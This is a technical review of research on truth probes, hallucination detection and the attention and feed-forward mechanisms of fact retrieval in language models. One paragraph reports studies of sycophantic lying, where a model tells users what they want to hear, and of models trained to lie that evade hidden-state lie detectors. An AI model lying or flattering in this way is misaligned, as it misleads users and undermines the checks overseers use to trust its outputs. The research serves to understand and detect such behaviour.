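CCS was right 71.2% of the time on average across five models and ten datasets, compared with 67.2% for the models' own answers and 83.7% for a probe trained with labels. The loss doesn't determine which end of the direction means "true", so the researchers used whichever reading was more accurate. Putting wrongly answered questions at the start of the prompt reduced the accuracy of one model, UnifiedQA, from 80.4% to 70.9%, while CCS's accuracy went from 82.1% to 83.8%. UnifiedQA's hidden states therefore kept information that its answers no longer reflected. The misleading prompt had little effect on most of the other models, so their results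 couldn't provide the same evidence.

### Negation and the truth direction

Levinstein and Herrmann (2023), in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, tested both methods and found that they "fail to generalize in very basic ways". The clearest failures involved negation, which Dubanowska, Żelaszczyk and colleagues (2025) summarise in *Representation-based Broad Hallucination Detectors Fail to Generalize Out of Distribution*. Negating the test sentences reduced Azaria and Mitchell's classifier to random accuracy, which suggests it had learned something like "true and contains no negation". The CCS probe identified sentences containing negations. *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) gives a likely reason. Subtracting the averages removes the most prominent difference between the two versions, but the next most prominent one need not be truth.

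Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, suggest that a probe trained only on sentences without "not" can learn how closely a sentence's words are associated instead of whether it is true. "The city of Paris is in France" is true and "The city of Paris is not in France" is false, but their words are equally closely associated. A probe that relies on association will get negated sentences backwards, so the training data should probably include negated sentences too. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026) reports this reversal in early layers (4 to 10), where probes trained on simple affirmative statements had an AUROC close to 0 on the negated versions, so they ranked nearly every false statement above the true ones. In the middle layers, the same kind of probe handled negation well.

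Marks and Tegmark trained probes on statements together with their opposites, so that association no longer predicted truth. In LLaMA-2 models, this improved accuracy on other datasets. In the versions with 13 and 70 billion parameters, probes trained only on number comparisons, such as "Sixty-one is larger than seventy-four", correctly labelled more than 95% of statements about the meanings of Spanish words. Probes trained to separate likely from unlikely text did worse than chance on datasets where false statements were more probable, so the truth probes weren't just detecting probable text.

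Marks and Tegmark then tested whether the truth direction affects the model's answers. They gave the model a statement about a Spanish word, asked it to complete "This statement is:" with TRUE or FALSE, and added the truth direction to its hidden states. A score of 0 meant no change, and 1 meant the model called false statements true as confidently as it did true ones. In the 13-billion-parameter model, a direction computed by subtracting averages scored 0.85 for turning false into true and 0.97 for the reverse. A direction from a fitted probe scored only 0.33 and 0.52, although the two directions classified the statements about equally well, so classification accuracy is evidently a poor guide to which direction the model uses.

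The experiment is less specific to truth than it looks, because the direction for likely text also scored 0.70 and 0.54, possibly because truth and probability correlate at 0.95 in the Spanish statements. The model was also judging a statement on request, and it might not use the same direction when it answers a question. Marks and Tegmark add that their statements are too simple and uncontroversial to separate "true" from "commonly believed", which is the difference that matters for the misconceptions in TruthfulQA.

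### Where the signal appears in an answer

Ready-made statements are easier to study than a model's own answers, which are longer and vary more. In *LLMs Know More Than They Show*, Orgad, Toker and colleagues (2024) let four Mistral and Llama models answer freely on ten datasets and trained linear probes to predict which answers were wrong. The probes' accuracy depended heavily on which token they read. The signal was strong right after the question, weakened as the model wrote, peaked at the exact answer ("Hartford" in "The capital of Connecticut is Hartford, an iconic city...") and rose again more weakly at the end.

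These are the AUROCs for Mistral-7B-Instruct:

| What predicts the error | Trivia | Common sense (Winobias) | Maths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest raw output score among the answer's tokens | 0.75 | 0.53 | 0.71 |
| Probe at the end of the question | 0.76 | 0.82 | 0.72 |
| Probe at the last token written | 0.71 | 0.82 | 0.74 |
| Probe at the exact answer | 0.85 | 0.92 | 0.92 |

The advantage over output scores varies between models. For Llama 3 8B Instruct on trivia, the probe reached 0.83 and the output scores 0.79.

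The probes transferred poorly between tasks. A probe trained on one dataset usually did better than chance on another, but rarely better than output scores, which need no training. The results were this weak even though the measure counted a perfectly reversed prediction as a success. The probes did transfer between some tasks that need similar skills, such as recalling trivia and recalling facts about films. Orgad and colleagues conclude that models have several skill-specific signals of truth instead of a universal one.

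### Right answers that the model encodes but doesn't give

Orgad and colleagues also used the probe to choose among 30 sampled answers to each question, picking the one it rated most likely to be right. Accuracy rose on all three tasks they tried. The gain was minimal on trivia questions that Mistral usually got right. It reached 30 to 40 points in some of the categories where the model usually gave one wrong answer, alternated between a right and a wrong answer, or gave many different answers. So the hidden states could indicate the right answer even when the model did not usually give it.

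The method can't help when the right answer never appears among the samples. Hidden states may also be less informative about errors that a model repeats, which are the ones that semantic entropy misses. Separate probes that predicted the pattern of a model's answers reached AUROCs of 0.84 to 0.90 for "many answers" but only 0.59 to 0.67 for "consistently incorrect".

Azaria and Mitchell suggest three reasons why a model might write something its hidden states mark as false:

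- It commits to one token at a time. After "Pluto is the smallest", few true endings remain, and GPT-4 continued with "dwarf planet in our solar system", which is false.
- There may be many right wordings and only one wrong one. If four right wordings have a probability of 15% each and a wrong one has 40%, the wrong one is the most probable single answer.
- Sampling sometimes picks an unlikely token.

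None of these involves a fault in attention, or any "decision" to lie.

How much hidden knowledge a study finds depends on which measures it compares. In *Inference-Time Intervention*, Li, Patel and colleagues (2023) report that probes on LLaMA-7B were 40 percentage points more accurate on TruthfulQA than the model's written answers. But labelling a given answer true or false is easier than writing a true one, and guessing gets half the labels right if the classes are balanced. The surface clues that Namjoo and colleagues found in TruthfulQA's answers could also help the probes.

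### Inference-time intervention

Li and colleagues tried to close this gap by changing the outputs of attention heads. Their method, inference-time intervention, has two stages. The selection stage works as follows:

1. Split TruthfulQA into 5,918 pairs of a question and an answer, each labelled true or false.
2. Run the model on each pair and record every attention head's output at the last token.
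3. Train a separate linear probe on each head, using four fifths of the pairs, and measure its accuracy on the rest.
4. Keep the heads with the most accurate probes. The researchers settled on 48.

Many heads did no better than chance, while the best one, in layer 14, reached 83.3%. For each selected head, the researchers computed a direction $\theta$ by subtracting its average output on false answers from its average output on true ones. While the model writes, they add this direction to the head's output at every token:

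$$x_{l+1} = x_l + \sum_{h} W_l^h\left(a_l^h + \alpha\, s_l^h\, \theta_l^h\right)$$

Here $x_l$ is the hidden state entering layer $l$, $a_l^h$ is the normal output of head $h$, and $W_l^h$ converts that output to the size of the hidden state. $s_l^h$ is the standard deviation of the head's outputs along $\theta_l^h$, and $\alpha$ is the size of the shift in standard deviations. They chose $\alpha$ = 15. For all other heads, $\theta_l^h$ is zero.

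The results on TruthfulQA, before and after the intervention, were:

| Model | Truthful | Truthful × informative | Multiple choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-7B | 31.6% → 49.1% | 30.5% → 43.5% | 25.7% → 25.9% |
| Alpaca | 32.7% → 66.6% | 32.5% → 65.1% | 27.8% → 31.9% |
| Vicuna | 55.6% → 88.6% | 51.5% → 74.0% | 33.3% → 38.9% |

Alpaca and Vicuna are versions of LLaMA trained to follow instructions. The LLaMA-7B row comes from a test that used only 5% of the questions to find the directions. In a separate comparison on LLaMA-7B, shifting activations along random directions raised the combined score by less than one point, while the chosen directions raised it by about 12, so disturbing the activations at random doesn't explain the effect.

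The answers also became less helpful. Vicuna's share of informative answers, calculated by dividing the combined score by the truthfulness score, fell from about 93% to 84%. As $\alpha$ increased, LLaMA-7B replied "I have no comment" more often, which TruthfulQA counts as truthful. The multiple-choice scores, which depend on whether the model gives a true answer more probability than the false ones, rose much less than the scores for written answers. Part of the improvement may therefore be a shift towards safer replies. However, the same directions raised multiple-choice accuracy on three other tests by 1.5 to 4.7 points.

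Although the method works on attention heads, it provides no evidence that faulty attention weights caused the false answers. The shift comes after the head has used its attention weights to mix the value vectors, and it is the same for every token and every question. Li and colleagues point out that one could build it permanently into the model as a constant added at each layer. Such a constant could compensate for a mistake made anywhere, including in a feed-forward layer. Choosing heads by probe accuracy doesn't locate the mistake either, because a head may pass on information that earlier layers computed. To test the attention weights, a researcher would have to change them while keeping the value vectors fixed, and see whether the answer changed.

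### Failure on new data

Dubanowska and colleagues examined detectors on RAGTruth, a set of model responses based on supplied material, in which the hallucinations are contextual. LLaMA-2 7B hallucinated in 86% of the responses that turned structured data into text, but in only 52% of its answers to questions and 46% of its summaries. They therefore tried a rule that ignores the response and flags every data-to-text task. Its AUROC was 0.71, compared with 0.70 for Azaria and Mitchell's classifier and 0.75 for the best published detector. A linear probe could identify the data-to-text prompts perfectly from the hidden states, so a detector could score well by recognising the task.

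Even that advantage disappeared on new data. A linear probe trained on RAGTruth had an AUROC of 0.80 on that dataset but 0.51 on SQuAD, a set of reading-comprehension questions. Azaria and Mitchell's classifier fell from 0.75 to 0.55. These results are a serious problem for building a general hallucination detector. They are weaker evidence against a signal of factual truth, because a response can be true and still have no support in the supplied text. However, Servedio et al. (2025) object that the studies that found such a signal often rely on synthetic statements that lack realism.

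### Better training data and the 2026 results

One reply is that the probes failed because their training data was too narrow. According to *Generalizable Probes for Detecting Factual Correctness in LLMs* (Bhandari, M R and colleagues, 2026), *On the Universal Truthfulness Hyperplane Inside LLMs* (2024) showed that training on several different datasets together improves transfer. Bhandari and colleagues instead use a single dataset and change the labels. They add the word "True" or "False" after each answer and train the probe to predict whether the added word is correct. Each answer appears equally often with each word, so its length or style alone can't predict whether the word is correct.

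These probes were trained on trivia questions and tested on two other question sets, HaluEval and PopQA. For Gemma 2 2B, their AUROC was 0.76 on trivia, 0.74 on HaluEval and 0.65 on PopQA. A conventional probe scored 0.77 on trivia, 0.65 on HaluEval and 0.54 on PopQA. Across three small models, the new probes did better in five of the six tests on the other question sets. The two kinds of probe also read different tokens, so the difference in labels may not fully explain the gap.

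The new labels also don't remove every shortcut. Suppose 70% of short answers are right and 70% of long ones are wrong. A probe could accept "True" after short answers and "False" after long ones, and be right 70% of the time without any information about truth. Bhandari and colleagues used small neural networks as probes, and these can learn combinations like this. They found that the probes transfer better, which is useful even if some shortcuts remain.

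*The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) proposes that hidden states contain truth directions of varying generality, rather than one universal signal or many specific ones. Linear probes transferred well between most kinds of truth, including definitions, empirical facts and logic, but failed on sycophantic lying, where a model tells users what they want to hear. Post-training moved the representation of sycophantic lying further from those of the other kinds. Deliberate falsehood is generally hard to detect. *Did you lie?* reports that detectors based on hidden states worked better in more capable models when a prompt asked for lies, but did much worse when the model had been trained to lie.

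Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues question what the successful probes measure. In *Masked by Consensus*, they used a model's hidden states at the question to predict whether it would answer correctly. On standard tests, another model's hidden states worked about as well as the model's own. They suspect this is because models tend to get the same questions right, which raises again the doubt that Kadavath and colleagues tested for P(IK).

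Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?*, argue that hidden states mainly reflect whether a model is recalling knowledge, not whether the result is true. They found that one type of hallucination forms distinct clusters in the hidden states and is easy to detect. Another type largely overlaps with factual answers, and standard detectors fail on it. If they are right, a model that names Sydney as Australia's capital because it strongly associates the two could have hidden states much like those of a model that correctly recalls Canberra.

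## How attention retrieves a learned fact, and how retrieval fails

A model that calls Sydney the capital of Australia may have no usable record of Canberra, or it may have one and pick the better-known city anyway. To tell which, we need to know how a model finds a fact when there is no supplied text to read it from. Take the prompt "The capital of New Zealand is". Retrieval seems to involve three steps:

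1. Attention heads in the first layers copy "New" into the hidden state at "Zealand". Without it, that state could just as well describe the Danish island of Zealand, where Copenhagen is.
2. Feed-forward layers add what the model has learned about New Zealand to the same hidden state, such as Wellington, Auckland and rugby.
3. Attention heads in later layers, working at the final word "is", pick out the attribute that fits "capital" and copy it there.

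### Where the attributes come from

Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, found evidence for the feed-forward step with a form of patching called causal tracing. They ran GPT-2 XL, which has 1.5 billion parameters and 48 layers, three times on each of 1,000 factual statements, such as one that places the Space Needle in Seattle:

1. In the clean run, they stored every hidden state.
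2. In the corrupted run, they added random noise to the vectors for the name, which hid much of what the statement was about. The probability of the right answer fell by 18.6 percentage points on average.
3. In the restoration run, they kept the noise but put one clean hidden state back.

The effect of a hidden state is the probability of the right answer in the restoration run minus its probability in the corrupted run. Restoring a single clean state at the last token of the name in layer 15 had one of the largest effects, recovering 8.7 percentage points, almost half of the probability lost to corruption. Restoring only the feed-forward output at that token recovered up to 6.6 points, compared with 1.6 for attention. Attention mattered more at the end of the prompt.

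They also restored a clean state while holding the feed-forward outputs at the same token to their corrupted values. States in the lowest layers then lost their effect, but states in higher layers mostly kept theirs. This suggests that the middle feed-forward layers turn a name into facts about the thing named. Holding the attention outputs fixed did not have a similar effect.

Meng and colleagues then treated one feed-forward layer as a lookup table and rewrote a single entry, with the name as the key. GPT-2 XL gave the new answer for 99.8% of 10,000 test facts. Ordinary fine-tuning of one layer reached 99.6%, so this result is weaker evidence about where facts are stored than it sounds. Hase and colleagues (2023) also changed facts by editing weights outside the places such methods identify, as Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023) note in *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive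 Language Models*.

The roles of attention and feed-forward layers in recalling facts may also differ between model families. *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?* (2025) reports that in Qwen-based models, early attention layers contribute more than feed-forward layers at the last token of the name. It also argues that Meng and colleagues' method of holding outputs fixed doesn't suppress attention enough, so its experiments block each part's output directly instead.

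### How later heads pick out the answer

Geva and colleagues traced how information travels from the name to the answer by blocking attention between chosen tokens, a test called attention knockout. The test uses the same kind of mask that stops tokens from attending to later ones. They ran it on GPT-2 XL and the 6-billion-parameter GPT-J with about 1,200 prompts each, using only prompts that the model answered correctly. They blocked several neighbouring layers at a time because information could otherwise pass between the tokens in the layer before.

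Blocking the final token's attention to the name in the middle and upper layers reduced the probability of the answer by up to 60%. Blocking its attention to the other words in earlier layers reduced that probability by 35–45%. The final token therefore receives information about what the question asks for before it receives information about the name.

The researchers used a method called the *logit lens* to see what the name's hidden state contained. They multiplied the state by the matrix that normally produces the model's output, which ranks every token in the vocabulary. For Joe Montana, GPT-J's top tokens included "football", "NFL" and "quarterback". In the upper layers, close to half of the top 50 tokens at the last token of a name, excluding common words, appeared in Wikipedia passages about the subject. Switching off ten consecutive early feed-forward layers in GPT-2 reduced this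 share by about 88%, while switching off attention reduced it by less than 30%. This agrees with the causal tracing results.

They then applied the logit lens to what attention adds at the final token. For 68% of GPT-2's prompts, the top token in at least one layer was the answer the model went on to give. Blocking attention to the name reduced this to 30%. Feed-forward layers at the final token produced a match for 31% of prompts. The answer's average rank in the name's hidden state was about 1,000, so the heads did more than pass on the most prominent attribute.

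Attention heads seem to store some facts as well as move them, so describing their role as "copying" is a simplification. In 30% of the cases where attention produced the answer in GPT-2, and 39% in GPT-J, a head's own weights linked the name to the answer. About a third of GPT-2's correct answers showed no match in attention, but the logit lens is approximate and could have missed some matches.

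The evidence for the first step, combining the tokens of a name, is less direct. The last token is the only one in the name that can draw on all the others, and the attributes build up there. But these experiments didn't isolate the attention heads that combine the tokens.

### Attention to the words that constrain the answer

Both studies mainly explain right answers, while *Attention Satisfies* (Yuksekgonul, Chandrasekaran and colleagues, 2023) examines wrong ones. It describes a question as a set of *constraints* that the answer has to satisfy. A question about when the basketball player Kobe Bryant was born has one constraint, his name. A request for a book by Ernest Hemingway published between 1923 and 1939 has two, the author and the dates.

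For each constraint token $c$, they measured what each head $h$ in layer $\ell$ moves from it to the last token of the prompt:

$$a_c^{\ell,h} = A_c^{\ell,h}\,\bigl(x_c^{\ell-1}\,W_V^{\ell,h}\bigr)\,W_O^{\ell,h}$$

Here $A$ is the attention weight, $x$ is the hidden state at $c$, $W_V$ turns it into a value vector, and $W_O$ converts the result to the size of the hidden state. The length of $a$ shows how much information the head moved from $c$. If a constraint has several tokens, its score is the largest among them, because the important token varies. In "Kelly Oubre Jr.", a player's name, "Oubre" got the most attention and "Jr." very little.

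The researchers tested Llama-2 models with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters on ten datasets with over 40,000 prompts. Accuracy was higher on prompts where the model drew more on the constraint. They then trained a linear probe to predict whether an answer was right from the attention weights $A$ alone, one for each head (5,120 in the largest model). As a baseline, they used the probability the model gave its answer. These are the AUROCs for the largest model:

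| Question | Probability | Attention | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basketball player's year of birth | 0.91 | 0.81 | 0.91 |
| Football team's founding year | 0.83 | 0.77 | 0.85 |
| Film's director | 0.75 | 0.73 | 0.80 |
| Song's performer | 0.85 | 0.79 | 0.85 |
| Organisation's headquarters | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.77 |
| Person's citizenship | 0.58 | 0.78 | 0.70 |
| Person's mother tongue | 0.82 | 0.98 | 0.97 |
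| Book by a given author in a given period | 0.76 | 0.84 | 0.86 |
| Nobel laureate born in a given city | 0.75 | 0.71 | 0.73 |
| Word with given first and last letters | 0.66 | 0.77 | 0.80 |

Across all three models and ten datasets, a probe trained on attention predicted errors better than the output probability in 12 cases, worse in 17 and equally well in one. The probe had the advantage of learning from labelled examples of each kind of question, whereas the probability needed no training. Combining the two usually worked best, so attention contains some information that the output probability lacks. Attention can also show which of two constraints an answer fails, and in the two smaller models, the first half of the layers was often enough to predict an error.

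A single probe trained on all seven kinds of one-constraint question did worse than separate probes, with an AUROC 0.02 to 0.10 lower for the largest model. That test used the same kinds of question for training and testing, so it doesn't show whether the probe would work on a new kind.

Yuksekgonul and colleagues didn't change the attention weights, so their results don't show that weak attention causes errors. One possible confounder is a basketball player's popularity, measured by the number of links on his Wikidata page. Popularity predicted whether the largest model got a player's birth year right (AUROC 0.74), and attention weights predicted popularity fairly well (rank correlation of at least 0.65). Attention predicted errors better than popularity did (AUROC 0.81), so popularity probably isn't the whole explanation.

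Weak attention could also result from a missing fact. If the feed-forward layers have added nothing useful to the hidden state for Kimmo Muurinen, one of the least popular players in the data, that state may contain little for later heads to match with "born in". Attention to his name would then be weak, and strengthening it wouldn't help.

### Missing attributes and wrong selections

Yu, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *Mechanistic Understanding and Mitigation of Language Model Non-Factual Hallucinations*, tried to separate these possibilities. They gave about 80,000 fill-in-the-blank facts to Pythia 6.9B, GPT-J and a 7-billion-parameter chat version of Llama-2. For each wrong answer, they used the logit lens to check whether the right answer ranked in the top 1% of the vocabulary in at least one feed-forward output at the last token of the name. If it did, they called the error an *extraction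 hallucination*, meaning that later heads failed to select an attribute that was there. If it didn't, they called the error an *enrichment hallucination*, meaning that the feed-forward layers failed to supply the attribute.

| Model | Accuracy | Errors from missing attributes | Errors from wrong selection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 | 49.7% | 22.1% | 77.9% |
| Pythia | 24.8% | 30.2% | 69.8% |
| GPT-J | 26.6% | 67.3% | 32.7% |

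These shares depend on the 1% cutoff, which is a rough test of whether a model has a fact. A common word such as "London" might rank in the top 320 of Llama-2's 32,000 tokens for many British names, even if the model doesn't link London to the person. The cutoff could also miss facts that the model can retrieve. In Geva and colleagues' successful retrievals, the answer had an average rank of about 1,000 in the name's hidden state, which is outside the top 1% of GPT-2's vocabulary. However, Yu and colleagues measured rank in a different vector.

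The two kinds of error also differ in ways that don't follow from the cutoff. In extraction errors, the name's input vector was strongly associated with the right answer (1.17 on the paper's scale) and even more strongly with the wrong one (1.69). In enrichment errors, both associations were weaker, at 0.47 and 0.81. Random noise in the name's vectors tipped the model towards the right answer 55% of the time in extraction errors, compared with 14% in enrichment errors, which fits the idea that the right answer was already a close competitor in extraction errors. Answering "Sydney" for the capital of Australia looks like an extraction error, while inventing a founding date for an obscure band looks like an enrichment error.

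To test for causation, Yu and colleagues measured how far the model preferred the wrong answer $o'$ to the right answer $o$ for a prompt $u$:

$$y = \log\frac{p(o' \mid u)}{p(o \mid u)}$$

They added noise to the name, kept the cases where this shifted the model towards the right answer, and patched individual outputs between the noisy and original runs. The largest effects came from early feed-forward layers at the name for enrichment errors, and from late attention layers just before the answer for extraction errors.

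This supports the two-failure account, but the evidence has several weaknesses. The paper describes the direction of the patch inconsistently, so it is unclear whether the test shows what repairs an answer or what breaks it. It also reports feed-forward effects only at the name and attention effects only at the end of the prompt, which leaves out other possible sources of error. Finally, noise can lower $y$ just by weakening the link between the name and the wrong answer. If noise makes "Australia" harder to recognise, "Sydney" becomes less likely even if nothing has repaired the retrieval of "Canberra".

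They also tested a repair. Alongside ordinary fine-tuning on the right answers, they rewarded the model when the logit lens showed more of the right answer in selected feed-forward outputs, and when it showed the right answer ahead of the wrong one in selected attention outputs. They trained on questions the model had got wrong, then tested it on rewordings of those questions:

| Model and questions | Ordinary fine-tuning | With the added reward |
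|---|---|---|
| Llama-2, Google search questions | 41.8% | 47.6% |
| Llama-2, TruthfulQA | 44.1% | 48.2% |
| Pythia, Google search questions | 37.9% | 46.9% |
| Pythia, TruthfulQA | 34.7% | 45.9% |
| GPT-J, Google search questions | 34.4% | 43.8% |
| GPT-J, TruthfulQA | 46.0% | 49.7% |

The models still correctly answered 89% to 96% of the questions they had answered correctly before. But the training supplied the answers used in the test, so the gains show that the method teaches facts better but don't show that it reduces hallucination about other facts. The reward also acted on both parts of the network at once, so the results can't show whether each repair fixes the error it was meant for.

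### When the retrieval circuit forms

Researchers can watch retrieval develop by training small models from scratch. In *How do language models learn facts?*, Zucchet, Bornschein and colleagues (2025) trained a transformer with eight layers and 44 million parameters on biographies of invented people. Each person had six attributes, such as a birthplace and an employer. To distinguish knowledge from memorised sentences, they tested the model on each person's attributes in wordings it hadn't seen for that person.

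Training went through three phases. First, the model quickly learned how common each attribute was overall. If 50 birthplaces were equally common, for example, it would give each a 2% probability for every person. Its performance then plateaued for a long time, and the plateau lasted longer when there were more people. Finally, it began to link individuals to their attributes.

During the plateau, the model attended more and more to the person's name when it was about to write an attribute, even though its performance didn't change. To test whether this affected learning, the researchers saved the attention weights from different stages of training and imposed them on a new model trained from scratch. With weights from after the plateau, the new model had no plateau. Weights from very early in training made learning slower than untrained ones did, probably because they favoured words that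 indicate the type of attribute over the name.

The likely reason is that errors can't train the right part of the network until attention connects the answer to the name. Before then, the correction for a wrong birthplace spreads over irrelevant words. The heads that gather a name at its last token formed within a few hundred steps, though Zucchet and colleagues warn that this may be specific to their setup. The three phases also appeared when they replaced attention with a recurrent design, which passes information along the text one token at a time. So moving information between tokens seems to be the bottleneck, whether or not the model does it with attention.

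Hallucination appeared at the same time as knowledge. As soon as the model started to learn about the people in its training data, it also began to give confident wrong answers about people it had never seen, although it was less confident than about familiar ones. The retrieval pathway suggests an explanation. Once the heads treat any name as something to look up, an unfamiliar name triggers a lookup too, and the feed-forward layers may return attributes stored under similar names. (Whether a signal of familiarity can block such an answer is a separate question.)

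The experiment probably exaggerates this effect. Its training data repeatedly described the same people, so training never penalised the model for being overconfident about unfamiliar ones. Ordinary text constantly introduces new names, so training on it discourages confident guesses about them.

Fine-tuning the model on facts about new people also damaged its knowledge of the old ones within the first few hundred steps. Its attention weights hardly changed, and the researchers reproduced the damage in a tiny network with no attention. The forgetting therefore seems to happen mainly in the feed-forward layers.

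### Questions that need two lookups

To answer some questions, a model has to use one fact to find another. To name John's maternal grandmother, it has to find his mother and then her mother. Mathematicians call this *function composition*. If $g$ gives a person's mother and $f$ gives that woman's mother, the answer is $f(g(\text{John}))$. Peng, Narayanan and Papadimitriou (2024), in *On Limitations of the Transformer Architecture*, proved that a single attention layer can't do this reliably when the lists of relatives are long enough.

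Their theorem is about facts listed in the prompt. Suppose one list gives the mothers of $n$ children, including "John's mother is Helen", and another gives the mothers of $n$ women, including "Helen's mother is Ruth". The layer has to produce the answer at the word "John" in the question. The proof counts how much information about the women can reach that word:

1. A head outputs a weighted average, which is a sum of value vectors divided by a sum of weights. The list of women contributes $d$ numbers to the first sum, where $d$ is the length of a value vector, and one number to the second. With $H$ heads and $p$ bits per number, that makes $H(d+1)p$ bits.
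2. These numbers can't depend on who John's mother is, because the layer reads both lists at the same time. They have to work for every woman she might be.
3. If each of the $n$ women could have any of $n$ mothers, there are $n^n$ possible lists. Telling them all apart takes $n \log_2 n$ bits.
4. If fewer bits get through, at least two different lists look the same to the layer. They disagree about some woman's mother, and if that woman is Helen, the layer gives the same answer for both lists and is wrong for at least one.

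With four women, there are 4⁴ = 256 possible lists, which takes 8 bits. Seven bits can distinguish only 128, so some lists must look the same. In general, if the layer falls short by $R = n\log_2 n - H(d+1)p$ bits, it answers wrongly with a probability of at least

$$\frac{R}{3n\log_2 n}$$

averaged over random lists and questions. This minimum never exceeds one third.

The original transformer had eight heads per layer, each with value vectors of 64 numbers. At 16 bits per number, a layer can pass on 8 × (64 + 1) × 16 = 8,320 bits, so the limit applies at about 855 women or more. With 2,000 women, the layer would get at least 21% of questions wrong. A layer of Llama-2 70B has 64 heads with vectors of 128 numbers, which raises the threshold to about 10,000 women.

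With two layers, the first can bring "Helen" to the word "John", and the second can then search for Helen's mother. Peng and colleagues acknowledge that their proof fails for multiple layers, which all current language models have. *Theoretical limitations of multi-layer Transformer* (2024) proves a similar limit for longer chains, showing that a task with L compositions in sequence is hard for a transformer with L layers. The proof treats each attention layer as one round of communication between parts of the prompt. *Strassen Attention, Split VC Dimension and Compositionality in Transformers* (2025) proposes a new attention mechanism that avoids the one-layer limit.

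Writing out the reasoning also helps. If the model writes "John's mother is Helen", even a single layer can then look up Helen's mother, because the name is now in the text. But longer chains need more written steps. For repeated composition, Peng and colleagues prove that one layer needs a number of steps at least proportional to $\sqrt{n/(Hdp)}$. In the cases used to prove this limit, that is roughly one step per link.

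Peng and colleagues also give examples of real failures, but the theorem can't explain them. In January 2024, they told GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Google's Bard that Aig was the son of Bef and that Caf was the son of Aig, then asked if Aig had any grandchildren. All three models said yes, although those facts aren't enough to tell. The prompt mentions only three people, far below the theorem's limit, and the models had many layers and could reason step by step. The examples were also selected, and the models are now old.

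The theorem doesn't cover learned facts either, because the model doesn't have to pass a list from the prompt through its attention heads. But retrieval could still fail because of the order of its steps. To name the capital of the country where a person was born, a model must first retrieve the country, then its capital. In GPT-2, attention usually extracts an answer in the upper layers, after most of the feed-forward layers that add attributes. If the model retrieves the country that late, it may have few layers left to look up the capital. If it wrote the country down first, the country would pass through all the layers again.

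## How a model recognises what it knows and decides whether to answer

A model that tries to look up facts about every name will sometimes attribute one person's facts to another. To reply "I don't know" instead, it needs a signal that the lookup will fail before it starts to answer. Researchers have found such a signal in the hidden state at the name, and changing that signal affects both refusals and attention.

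### Splitting a hidden state into features

Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, found this sign with *sparse autoencoders*. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that rewrites a hidden state $x$ as a sum of a few directions from a large learned set:

$$x \approx b + \sum_j a_j(x)\,d_j$$

Here $b$ is a constant, $d_j$ is a direction, and $a_j(x)$ is how strongly that direction is present, which is zero for nearly every $j$. Training penalises both the reconstruction error and the number of directions in use. Suppose the set contains (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8), and the hidden state is (1.2, 1.6). The hidden state equals 1.2 times the first direction plus 1.6 times the second, and it also equals 2 times the third. Training favours the second version because it uses only one direction.

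Researchers call the directions found this way *features*. A feature often matches something a person can name, and it is active when its $a_j$ is above zero. Unlike a probe, a sparse autoencoder learns its directions without labels, so researchers use labels only when they search the features for a particular meaning.

### Features for known and unknown names

Ferrando and colleagues collected basketball players, films, cities and songs from the Wikidata database, and had the 2- and 9-billion-parameter versions of Google's Gemma 2 complete facts about each one. They called an entity "known" if the model got at least two facts right and "unknown" if it got them all wrong, and dropped the rest. They acknowledge that some labels will be mistaken, since a model can correctly guess facts about a film it doesn't know, or get the few tested facts wrong about a film it does know.

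For every feature, they measured how often it was active at the last token of known names and of unknown names, and scored it by the difference. A feature active on 80% of unknown names and 5% of known ones would score 0.75. They wanted features that worked for all four types of entity, so they picked the feature whose lowest score across the types was highest. The best features were in the middle layers.

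In the smaller model, the resulting "unknown" feature is active on "Michael Joordan", "20 Angry Men" and a made-up Beatles song, "Turquoise Submarine". The "known" feature is active on the real names and titles. The researchers also tested the titles of 283 songs released after the models' training data ended. The unknown features were active more often on these titles, and the known features less often.

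To find out whether the features affect refusals, they asked the chat version of the 2-billion-parameter model 100 questions about unknown entities. It declined some of them. They then changed the model in three ways:

- Steering along the unknown direction, at the end of the name and the tokens that close the user's message, made it refuse almost every question.
- Steering along the known direction reduced refusals slightly. When asked about Wilson Brown, a basketball player who doesn't exist, the model normally declined, but with this steering it made up an answer.
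- Editing the weights so that no part of the network could write along the unknown direction greatly reduced refusals.

The weight edit is the most informative of the three because it removes the direction, which tests whether the model relies on it. Apparently it does. The steering vectors were about twice as long as the hidden state, so their effects reveal little about normal use. Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B showed similar but weaker effects.

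The sparse autoencoders were trained on the base model, which had not been trained to refuse. Their features still controlled refusals in the chat model, so post-training seems to have connected refusal to a signal that already existed. The features had less effect on what the model said about its own knowledge. When asked whether it was sure it knew an entity, the model leaned towards "yes" even for unknown ones, and steering changed this only a little.

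### How the features change attention

Ferrando and colleagues also examined the later heads that fetch a fact from the name. In Gemma 2 2B, two of the most important of these heads, in layers 18 and 20, attended much more to known names than to unknown ones. This fits the link Yuksekgonul and colleagues found between attention and accuracy, and Ferrando and colleagues also tested for a cause. Steering the name's last token along the unknown direction lowered these heads' attention to that token, even for known names, while steering along the known direction raised it. They used a random vector of the same length as a comparison and concluded that the features regulate attention.

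Adding a direction to the name's hidden state probably affects attention through the key, which each head computes from that state. If the changed key matches the query less well, the attention weight on the name falls.

Weak attention to a name before a wrong answer may therefore result from something earlier layers have already detected about the name, in which case the head is working normally. The weakness may even be useful, because a head that attends weakly to an unfamiliar name avoids retrieving facts about a similar one.

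The experiment doesn't establish that refusals depend on the drop in attention. Steering the name's hidden state alters the value vectors and the feed-forward layers' input as well as the keys, and any of these changes could cause the refusal. The researchers also measured attention on fill-in-the-blank prompts but refusals on questions. A direct test would steer the name while holding the attention weights fixed, then check whether the model still refused. Steering along the unknown directions also had a weaker effect on attention in the larger model, Gemma 2 9B.

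### A separate signal of uncertainty

A model can store many facts about a film but not who wrote its music. Ferrando and colleagues therefore looked for features that predict a wrong answer to a particular question. They used only questions that the chat model had answered, correctly or incorrectly, and read its hidden state just before the answer began.

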